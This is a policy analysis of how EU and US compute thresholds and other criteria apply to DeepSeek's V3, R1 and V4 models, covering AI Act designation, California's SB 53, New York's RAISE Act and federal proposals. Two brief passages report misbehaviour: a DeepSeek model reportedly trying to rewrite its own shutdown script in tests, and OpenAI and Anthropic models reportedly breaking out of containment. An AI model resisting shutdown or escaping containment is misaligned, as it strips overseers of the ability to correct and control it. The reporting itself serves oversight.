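DeepSeek has until 2 August 2027 to meet the remaining duties for V3 and R1, because both were on the market before August 2025. V3 will then be more than two and a half years old. The summary of its training data could give some indication of how much text from OpenAI's models it was trained on, although the Act requires only a "sufficiently detailed" summary, not the data itself. Models released after 2 August 2025, including V4-Pro, have no such grace period.

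Some of the upper tier's duties fit open models poorly. The cybersecurity duty is meant partly to prevent theft of a model's weights, but anyone can already download an open model's weights. A provider can track serious incidents on its own servers, but it cannot monitor copies that other people run. If the Commission moved R1 into the upper tier now, DeepSeek could evaluate the model and document its risks, but it could not withdraw the copies people have already downloaded.

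### Classification below the threshold

Article 51(1) sets out two ways a model can be placed in the upper tier. Under point (a), a model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, assessed with technical tools such as benchmarks. A model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations is presumed to have such capabilities. Under point (b), the Commission can designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who support the Act's enforcement.

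Read literally, point (a) covers any model with frontier capabilities, whatever its compute. In practice, a provider whose model is below the compute threshold has little reason to notify the Commission. The Commission's FAQ describes the duty to notify only for models that meet the threshold, and the Commission has not set a capability level at which a model counts as high-impact. A model like V3 would therefore probably enter the upper tier only if the Commission decided it should.

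Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission should consider when it designates a model. Pinsent Masons names several of the criteria, including the model's size, its training data, its compute and its registered users. The annex also covers benchmark results and the model's reach in the EU market. The evidence for V3 and R1 is mixed:

| Criterion | V3 and R1 | Does it favour designation? |
|---|---|---|
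| Number of parameters | 671 billion in total, 37 billion active | yes by the total, no by the active count |
| Size of the training data | 14.8 trillion tokens | yes, close to Llama 3.1 405B, which is above the threshold |
| Training compute | about 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP | no |
| Benchmark results | at release, V3 was ten points behind o1 on Epoch AI's index and R1 three | more for R1 than for V3 |
| Reach and registered users | a widely used app, plus downloads that nobody can fully count | probably |

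The annex does not specify how to weigh these criteria, so the Commission has a lot of discretion. Under the annex as adopted in 2024, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. This test works for a model sold through an API, where every customer has an account, but less well for downloaded weights, because a company that runs R1 on its own machines does not register with DeepSeek.

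Pinsent Masons considered it "highly likely" that the Commission would at least consider designating a mainstream app like DeepSeek, whether or not the model met the compute threshold. The capability argument for designating R1 was strongest in January 2025, when R1 nearly matched o1, but the rules for general-purpose models did not apply until August. That month OpenAI released GPT-5, which scores about ten points higher than R1 on Epoch AI's index. That gap equals about nine months of progress at the rate Epoch AI measured, 14 points a year. The argument has weakened further as newer models have come out, and only R1's reach could still support a designation.

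### The Commission's reaction in 2025

In spring 2025 Pinsent Masons reported that DeepSeek had prompted discussions inside the Commission about updating the threshold. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that many models probably exceeded the threshold, while DeepSeek had reached frontier capabilities with less compute. He said the threshold should be adjusted over time and "supplemented with benchmarks and indicators for model capability", and added that the AI Office can designate models based on their capabilities.

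Regnier accepted DeepSeek's results as evidence that compute alone was not enough, but did not say whether the threshold should go up or down, or when. Benchmarks would address the problem more directly than a new compute threshold, because they could identify a capable model regardless of how much compute was used to train it. But they would lack one advantage of compute, which a developer can estimate before the model exists.

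The Commission had already asked for scientific advice. Its Joint Research Centre, which provides research for EU policy, ran a pool of 15 outside experts from September 2024 to June 2025. They produced six studies, including one by Erben and colleagues on compute thresholds. The others include a proposal for identifying high-impact capabilities, a study of safety benchmarks and one on using a model's reach as a criterion for systemic risk. Together they cover most of what the Commission would need to classify models without using compute. The editors stress that the recommendations are the experts' own, not the Commission's.

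Erben and colleagues recommended using compute to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for regulatory scrutiny. They advised against setting the threshold to track a fixed level of capability, because better training methods keep reducing the compute needed to reach it. Their threshold would have to rise as the largest training runs grew, so they proposed regular reviews, with regulators and expert groups monitoring developments in between.

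This advice would not have brought V3 into the upper tier. If many models already exceeded 10^25 FLOP, V3, at a third of that level, would not have been among the top 20 by compute. Erben and colleagues still considered compute the best measure available before a model is released. A regulator who followed their advice would need another way to find efficient models like V3.

In a footnote to their study, Erben and colleagues wrote that, of the several companies that had recently released reasoning models, only DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training methods or how it divided its compute. Much of their guidance therefore rested on limited data and informal conversations with employees of AI companies. They added that they would probably have made different recommendations a year earlier. That is a reason to review the rule often, but it also makes it harder to give companies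 a stable one.

### Pressure to raise the threshold and to lower it

The main argument for raising the threshold is that it covers too many models. If a hundred or more models exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, as Kumar and Manning forecast, most of them will be well behind the frontier. Their providers would have to evaluate them and assess their risks, or argue for an exemption, and the AI Office would have to read the results.

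The political climate in 2025 also favoured a higher threshold. Pinsent Masons noted that Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness had criticised the extra requirements for general-purpose models, and that US Vice President JD Vance had called the EU's approach paralysing. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had promised to "cut red tape", and raising the threshold would have fitted that promise.

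DeepSeek supplied the argument for lowering the compute threshold. The threshold would have to fall to about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to cover V3. But any threshold low enough to cover V3 would also cover Meta's much weaker Llama 3 70B, which took about twice as much compute. Lowering the threshold to include efficient models would therefore also bring in many weaker ones.

Raising the threshold tenfold, to 10^26 FLOP, would leave out GPT-4, Llama 3.1 405B and, going by Kaplan's disclosure, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026. The Commission could do this safely only if it were willing to regularly designate capable models below the threshold, and each designation needs evidence and a decision. The AI Office would therefore have more work whether the threshold was raised or lowered.

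### No visible change by December 2026

The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 explained how to count compute but did not change the 10^25 threshold. In April 2026 the threshold was still under discussion. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, an article for the regulatory news service MLex, wrote that tens of models were expected to exceed it in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. Bertuzzi called the issue an early test of whether the Act could keep up with the market while remaining predictable for companies.

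The 2026 amendments to the Act, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, left the 10^25 threshold unchanged. The Council and the Parliament adopted them on 29 May, according to European Parliament Research. The Commission can still change the threshold without another law, because Article 51(3) lets it do so by a delegated act, a measure that takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects.

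There is no sign that the Commission has used that power since, or that it has designated DeepSeek or anyone else. The evidence is mostly an absence of reports. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, a notice from 25 November 2026, describes the panel's work and refers to the AI Office's first enforcement actions, but mentions no new threshold, qualified alert or designation. A short notice could omit these, but the Commission would probably announce something as important as a first designation.

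The delay is partly because the institutions are new. The Commission appointed the panel only in June 2026, so for the first ten months the rules applied, there was no panel to raise an alert about an efficient model. At the November meeting, the experts were still deciding the scope of their first projects, on evaluations and on risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control.

The AI Office had begun enforcement elsewhere, sending its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. The office also opened tools for complaints and whistleblowing, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. Mätzler, whose firm represents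 model providers, did not name the recipients. The European Commission has said that later requests to OpenAI and Anthropic concerned incidents in which their models had broken out of containment.

If a model is just below the threshold, a request for information could require its provider to explain how it calculated the model's compute, which is otherwise hard for outsiders to check.

### V4-Pro, just under the line

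DeepSeek's V4 models show how much can depend on such a calculation. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two mixture-of-experts models. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, and DeepSeek pre-trained it on 33 trillion tokens. The standard approximation gives

6 × (49 × 10^9) × (33 × 10^12) ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

This is 97% of the threshold, about 3 × 10^23 FLOP short, and nearly three times the compute used to pre-train V3. Even if the published figures were rounded down from 49.5 billion parameters and 33.5 trillion tokens, the total would be 9.95 × 10^24 FLOP, still below the threshold.

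Counting the operations that the approximation leaves out could well put V4-Pro above the threshold before any post-training. V4-Pro reaches 10^25 FLOP if each token takes 303 billion operations in pre-training instead of 294 billion. In V3, attention added about 30 billion operations per token to the simple formula, more than three times what V4-Pro would need. V4's form of attention needs fewer operations, so the V3 figure does not apply directly. But DeepSeek also trained V4 to handle texts of up to a million tokens, and attention takes more operations on longer texts. Like V3, V4 is also trained to predict extra tokens, which adds a little more.

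The guidelines allow a 30% margin of error, so they do not settle whether V4-Pro crosses the threshold. An estimate of 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP could reflect a true total of up to 1.26 × 10^25. DeepSeek could use the simple formula in good faith and conclude that V4-Pro falls below the threshold, while another provider that counted every operation in the same run might have to notify the Commission.

DeepSeek did the post-training in two stages. It first made a set of expert models, each for one kind of task, such as mathematics, programming or following instructions, by fine-tuning the base model and then applying reinforcement learning. (These experts are complete models, unlike the blocks inside a mixture-of-experts model.) It then combined their abilities in a single model through on-policy distillation, in which the single model generates its own answers and training brings its probabilities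 for each token closer to those of the expert models.

Under the Commission's counting rules, the two stages have a different status. Distillation changes the parameters of the released model, so it counts. The experts are parent models, so DeepSeek need not count their training, provided the released model did not start from the weights of one of them. The table shows how much of each item would fill the gap of 3 × 10^23 FLOP on its own:

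| Item | Does it count? | Amount that would take V4-Pro past 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and other operations missing from the simple formula | yes | 9 billion operations per pre-training token |
| Distilling the experts into the final model | yes | about 600 billion tokens |
| Generating non-public synthetic data for pre-training | yes | about 4 trillion tokens written by a model of V3's size |
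| Training the experts | no, unless the final model inherited their weights | five experts with as much reinforcement learning as R1 |
| Failed experiments and ablations | no | not applicable |

The estimate for distillation assumes ten operations per active parameter for each token: two for the student to generate it, two for a teacher to assess it and six to train the student on it. At that rate, it would take 600 billion tokens to close the gap. This is less than 2% of the pre-training data, but it equals about 75 million answers of 8,000 tokens, and DeepSeek used only about 5.3 million answers to train R1-Zero. If the text came from long sessions in which a model uses tools, six million sessions of 100,000 tokens would be enough.

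The amount of synthetic data needed also depends on how much DeepSeek discarded, because the compute used for rejected samples counts too. If DeepSeek had kept only one sample in ten, 400 billion tokens of synthetic text in the final data would be enough.

If post-training had taken the same share of compute for V4-Pro as for R1, about 1.5%, the total would be 9.85 × 10^24 FLOP, still below the threshold. But developers have used much more compute for reinforcement learning since R1. Repeating R1's reinforcement learning on a model with 49 billion active parameters would take about 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP. Training five experts to that extent would take 3.3 × 10^23, slightly more than the gap between V4-Pro's pre-training compute and the threshold. The exemption for parent models, which hardly mattered for R1, could therefore decide V4-Pro's classification.

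DeepSeek described V4-Pro as a preview, and a later version could also exceed the compute threshold. If that version starts from V4-Pro's weights, V4-Pro's training compute counts toward its total, so another 3% would be enough.

Even if V4-Pro crossed the threshold, DeepSeek could argue that it does not belong in the upper tier because it does not match the most advanced models. DeepSeek's own report, *DeepSeek-V4*, would support that argument, as it puts V4-Pro about three to six months behind the frontier in reasoning. The US government's testers put the gap at about eight months overall. According to the European Commission, a provider's extra duties end only when the provider learns that the Commission has accepted its arguments. If the Commission rejects them, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold.

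### V4-Flash and the problem with a lower threshold

V4-Flash, the smaller model, has 13 billion active parameters and 32 trillion training tokens, which gives

6 × (13 × 10^9) × (32 × 10^12) ≈ 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP

Post-training could not plausibly have brought the total training compute to 10^25 FLOP, because DeepSeek would have had to use three times as much compute on post-training as on pre-training.

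V4-Flash's pre-training took about a quarter less compute than V3's. Yet in DeepSeek's own tests, reported in *DeepSeek-V4*, V4-Flash's base model beat that of V3.2, a later and stronger version of V3, on most benchmarks. In the same tests, when allowed to reason at length, the model performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro on complex reasoning, though it trailed V4-Pro in factual knowledge and on the hardest agentic tasks.

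A threshold of 3 × 10^24 FLOP, just low enough to cover V3, would therefore have missed V4-Flash sixteen months later. The Commission would have to keep lowering the threshold to cover models as capable as V3, and each reduction would also cover more models that are weaker than their compute suggests. Designation avoids that problem, but V4-Flash would be hard to designate for its capabilities because stronger models were already available when it came out.

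### DeepSeek's own definition of risk

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a policy for managing what it calls systemic risk. The policy sorts models into tiers by comparing their capabilities with those of rival models, without considering compute. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek places a model in one of three tiers for each area, as TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reported. A model with average results overall can therefore be in the top tier for cyberattacks.

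Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) gives the definitions:

| Tier | Capability in the risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | below the strongest open-weight model | the usual safety assessment |
| L2 | at least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | analysis of DeepSeek's red lines, measures to reduce the risk, and approval by an ethics committee |
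| L3 | at least equal to the frontier models | evidence of a sufficient safety margin below the red lines, a written record, and the committee's approval |

The L3 tier resembles the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities, since both compare a model with the most advanced ones. But DeepSeek also compares its models with the best weights already available for download, to judge how much danger a new release would add. A weakness of this method is that the L1 limit rises whenever any company publishes a more dangerous model, and DeepSeek can then release a slightly weaker one under its ordinary procedure. The red lines are supposed to set a limit that does not depend on what competitors release, but the additional red-line analysis begins only at L2.

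DeepSeek tests models without the safety filters that run on its own servers, because those filters do not come with the weights. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the safety organisation Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the filters and 12% with them. Approval for DeepSeek's app or API therefore does not cover the weights, which need a separate decision.

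The policy also treats capability as only part of the risk. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策* (刘, 2026) reported that DeepSeek distinguishes a model that can deceive people from one that also tends to do so, and considers the resources a model can use and where it runs. Training compute gives no information about any of these.

The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from DeepSeek's management and its safety, legal and other teams, and may invite outside experts. ChinaTechNews noted that the policy relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, and that DeepSeek does not promise to publish its full analysis of safety margins. With each future release, DeepSeek must state which risks it evaluated and why it published the model. Outsiders may not see enough of the evidence to check those reasons. 刘 also questioned whether companies will keep such voluntary commitments when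 they conflict with commercial interests.

DeepSeek's policy shares the term "systemic risk" with the AI Act, but that does not show that EU law prompted the policy. IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* (2026) reported that DeepSeek uses the term interchangeably with "frontier risk" to mean large-scale harm that advanced general-purpose models might cause. The policy's red lines draw on a Chinese framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The policy could still help DeepSeek in Europe, because the Act requires providers in the upper tier to evaluate their models and assess the risks. It applies only to models that DeepSeek has yet to release, so it does not affect V3, R1 or the V4 previews, whose weights are already public.

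## What did American lawmakers take from the episode?

DeepSeek seems to have changed American law very little. The usual American compute threshold, 10^26 FLOP, is ten times higher than the EU's, and V3 and R1 never came close to it. That threshold was in use before V3 existed, and California and New York both adopted it afterwards. New York's legislature passed a clause on distilled models that looked relevant to DeepSeek, but removed it before the law took effect.

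### Thirty times below the threshold

The 10^26 figure comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It required companies to tell the government about any model they trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, but lawmakers kept using the number. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that American bills often combine a high compute threshold inspired by the order with a test of cost or revenue. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both do this.

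| Rule | Models covered | Developers covered |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023–25) | above 10^26 FLOP | any |
| SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | above 10^26 FLOP | any, with more duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | above 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in compute costs, or distilled from such a model at a cost above $5 million | those that have spent over $100 million on training such models |
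| RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | above 10^26 FLOP | mainly those above $500 million in annual revenue |

V3's training compute of 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP is 3.4% of the American threshold of 10^26. Including experiments would not put V3 over the threshold, since the highest estimate with all of them counted is 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about a third of the threshold. Misreporting by DeepSeek is also unlikely to change this, because V3 would have needed about 450 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold, thirty times the number DeepSeek reported.

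According to DLA Piper (2025), New York's RAISE Act covers frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state. That would include a Chinese model offered to New Yorkers, so DeepSeek's nationality would not have exempted it.

### The California report

Californians were already arguing about thresholds before V3. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill to regulate models that cost more than $100 million to train, about eighteen times what DeepSeek later reported for V3. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. V3 later gave some support to his objection.

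Newsom then asked three experts to lead a study of how the state should govern such models. The study produced *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), published as a draft in March and in final form in June. It lists R1 among the frontier models of the time and cites it as evidence that building a model with a given level of performance now takes less compute. The report attributes this to models using more compute when they answer. That explains only part of DeepSeek's efficiency, since V3 needed little training compute even without R1's long reasoning.

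Bommasani and colleagues also cite DeepSeek in the report as a reason not to base thresholds on company size. They warn that such thresholds could miss important developers, because small organisations can build influential and potentially risky models. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may also look small by measures such as headcount, while a huge firm in another industry could qualify just by experimenting with AI.

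The report concluded that training compute "should not be used alone". Besides the problems posed by better algorithms, distillation and computation at the time of use, it notes that training compute does not show how widely people will use a model. DeepSeek's models illustrate all of these problems, though the report does not mention the company in that passage.

They advised using compute, if at all, as an easy first filter to find developers that deserve a closer look. The threshold has to be low enough for capable models to reach the next stage. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP, or even the EU's 10^25, would have screened out V3 before anyone tested it.

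### How SB 53 combines compute and revenue

Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. Under the law, a model's compute total includes the training of any earlier model it builds on, so R1's total would include V3's. Every developer of a model above 10^26 FLOP must publish basic information about it and report serious incidents. Those whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous year must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

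SB 53 uses revenue as well as compute, but the revenue criterion only narrows the group of companies with the heaviest duties. Revenue matters only if a developer has a model above the compute threshold. A second criterion could cover V3 only if it were an alternative to that threshold, as designation is in the EU. Bommasani and colleagues warned about company-level measures like revenue, but they also advised lawmakers to choose thresholds that fit the purpose of the rule, and a revenue threshold does spare companies that can't afford the paperwork.

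The California report's influence is clearest in SB 53's review clause. By 1 January 2027, and annually after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It has to consider how early a company can tell that the law applies, how complicated that is to work out, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Bommasani and colleagues had proposed nearly the same considerations. The legislature would have to pass any changes the department recommends. In the law's preamble, the legislature also acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

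### New York's clause on distilled models

The 2025 version of the RAISE Act had a second way for a model to qualify as a frontier model. According to the National Law Review, a model qualified if its developer had made it by distilling a frontier model and the compute for the new model cost more than $5 million.

That floor is just below the $5.576 million DeepSeek reported for V3. The sponsors, Assembly member Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, introduced the bill in March 2025, a few weeks after American officials accused DeepSeek of distillation. DeepSeek may well have influenced the clause, but this evidence is circumstantial, and it is unclear whether the sponsors cited the company.

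The clause probably would not have covered V3 and R1 even if the accusations were true. It applied only if the teacher model was a frontier model, which usually meant more than 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in compute. Epoch AI's estimates for GPT-4o, the most obvious candidate, are below that level. The bill's duties also applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million in total on training frontier models. DeepSeek reported training costs of $5.9 million for V3 and R1 together.

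This spending test also weakens an objection in Burgher Gray's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). The law firm argued that the clause would burden a startup that had $30 million in capital and had spent $5 million on distillation. It said the startup would have to write safety protocols for disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause $1 billion in damage. But a company with $30 million could hardly have spent $100 million on training, so the 2025 bill would have exempted it.

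Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, and the legislature amended it the following spring. The amendment removed both the distillation clause and the $100 million cost test for models, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, it replaced the test of a developer's total spending with a revenue test identical to California's and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The definition that takes effect on 1 January 2027 covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of how a developer made them, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

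Both law firms describe the amendment as bringing New York into line with California, which has no distillation clause. Lawmakers could therefore have removed New York's clause without changing their minds about distillation. The removal mainly affects companies that train on other developers' models, since a company that distils its own frontier model is still a frontier developer.

Dropping the cost test, on the other hand, made the definition slightly broader. At V3's reported prices, 10^26 operations would cost about $160 million. Under that test, a developer that could do the same work at half the price would have fallen below the $100 million limit and avoided the law.

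### Alternatives to a compute threshold

Measures other than compute have gained support since DeepSeek. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) warns that more efficient designs may make compute-based definitions unsustainable, and lists alternatives such as benchmark results, revenue, the number of users and the uses of a model.

One option is to regulate companies by their spending. In July 2025 Anthropic proposed transparency rules for frontier developers with at least $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in spending on research, development or capital, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*. DeepSeek's revenue would almost certainly have been below that threshold in January 2025, since the company had only just become widely known and charged very little for its models.

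DeepSeek's spending is harder to judge. Interconnects' estimate of about $500 million a year is half of Anthropic's limit. SemiAnalysis's estimate of $1.6 billion for servers exceeds the limit, but it covers several years of purchases and includes machines that High-Flyer used for trading. An American regulator would have needed the private Chinese company's accounts to settle the matter. Because this approach exempts small developers, it costs them almost nothing, but it would also miss a small company that built a dangerous model.

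Capability tests would not depend on compute or company size. A general index like Epoch AI's would probably have flagged R1, because R1 was close to o1. A hacking test might not have, since the original R1 did badly on such tasks in the US government's later evaluation. If a rule is meant to prevent cyberattacks, it may be right to leave out such a model.

The rule could be expensive for smaller developers, because someone has to test a model to find out whether it is covered. Bommasani and colleagues add that it is still unclear which evaluations are trustworthy enough to use. Timing is also a problem, because DeepSeek published R1's weights on the day it announced the model, and only a test before release could have kept them from spreading.

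A low compute threshold could limit the number of tests. A threshold of 10^24 FLOP would have covered V3 and R1 but excluded most small developers. Pistillo and Villalobos counted fewer than 40 organisations with models above that level at the end of 2024.

A rule based on the number of users would have covered DeepSeek only after R1 became popular, and the count would have left out people who ran downloaded copies. Such a rule would place little burden on developers with few users.

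Bommasani and colleagues also pointed to the EU's power of designation, which rests on a combination of criteria. With a similar power, American officials could have designated R1 in January 2025 if they had moved quickly. Small developers would face little paperwork but more uncertainty, because they couldn't calculate in advance whether a regulator would designate them.

### The dispute over a federal cutoff

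In 2026 the debate moved to Congress, over a proposal to use the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, 2026), published in June and written mainly for the federal government, would cover developers that train models above that threshold and also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These companies would have to test their models for catastrophic risks, publish the results and hire independent evaluators. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year.

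Compared with its 2025 proposal, Anthropic had added a compute test and raised the revenue limit fivefold. It also acknowledged that dangerous models may take less compute in the future, and that a threshold based on capabilities might then make sense.

In October, a draft bill based on the framework leaked. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, called it "a translation of those ideas into legislative language" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, 2026). David Sacks, the former Trump adviser who had accused DeepSeek of distillation, attacked the draft on X, writing that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

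Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Amodei again called for a federal law. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, Sacks said the proposed cutoff of 10^25 FLOP was about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP used to train leading models. He argued that small firms and independent developers would have to pay to comply with rules meant for much stronger systems, while the largest companies could absorb the expense more easily.

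Kaplan's disclosure four days later puts most of Anthropic's 2026 models below 10^26 FLOP, or less than ten times the proposed cutoff. Sacks's figure could still be right for the strongest models, whose training compute Anthropic has not published.

Sacks has a stronger point about cost. At the prices DeepSeek reported for V3, 10^25 operations cost about $16 million. Many startups can afford that, and the price is likely to fall, so the compute test alone would cover more and more small companies. But the EconoTimes account of his remarks leaves out the revenue and spending conditions in Anthropic's framework, which would exempt most of these companies. If the bill keeps those conditions, a startup would come under it only after growing very large, which may be what Sacks meant by "eventually".

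The proposal would not have covered DeepSeek in January 2025 either, because V3 was below the compute threshold. V4-Pro would now be a borderline case on compute, as it is in the EU.

Safety advocates criticized the draft as too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objected that evaluators could certify themselves and that the government would have to persuade a court before blocking a dangerous model. Both the draft and the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill that Hashim considers stronger, would override SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law. If Congress passed either, California's yearly review of its definitions could lose much of its purpose.

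### Export controls

Chinese models also come up in the wider debate about American competitiveness. When the Chinese model Kimi K3 beat leading American systems on several benchmarks in July 2026, Sacks warned that the US could lose the AI race and argued for light regulation, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026).

On export controls, people drew opposite lessons from DeepSeek. Brookings thought the controls could be backfiring, while Amodei and the House committee that investigated DeepSeek wanted stricter ones because they believed the company would have achieved more with more chips. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* cites the company's chief, Liang Wenfeng, in support of the controls, and Liang did say in a 2024 interview that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips rather than money. V3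 is weak evidence for either view. If DeepSeek trained it on H800s bought before the ban of October 2023, V3 can't show how well that ban has worked.
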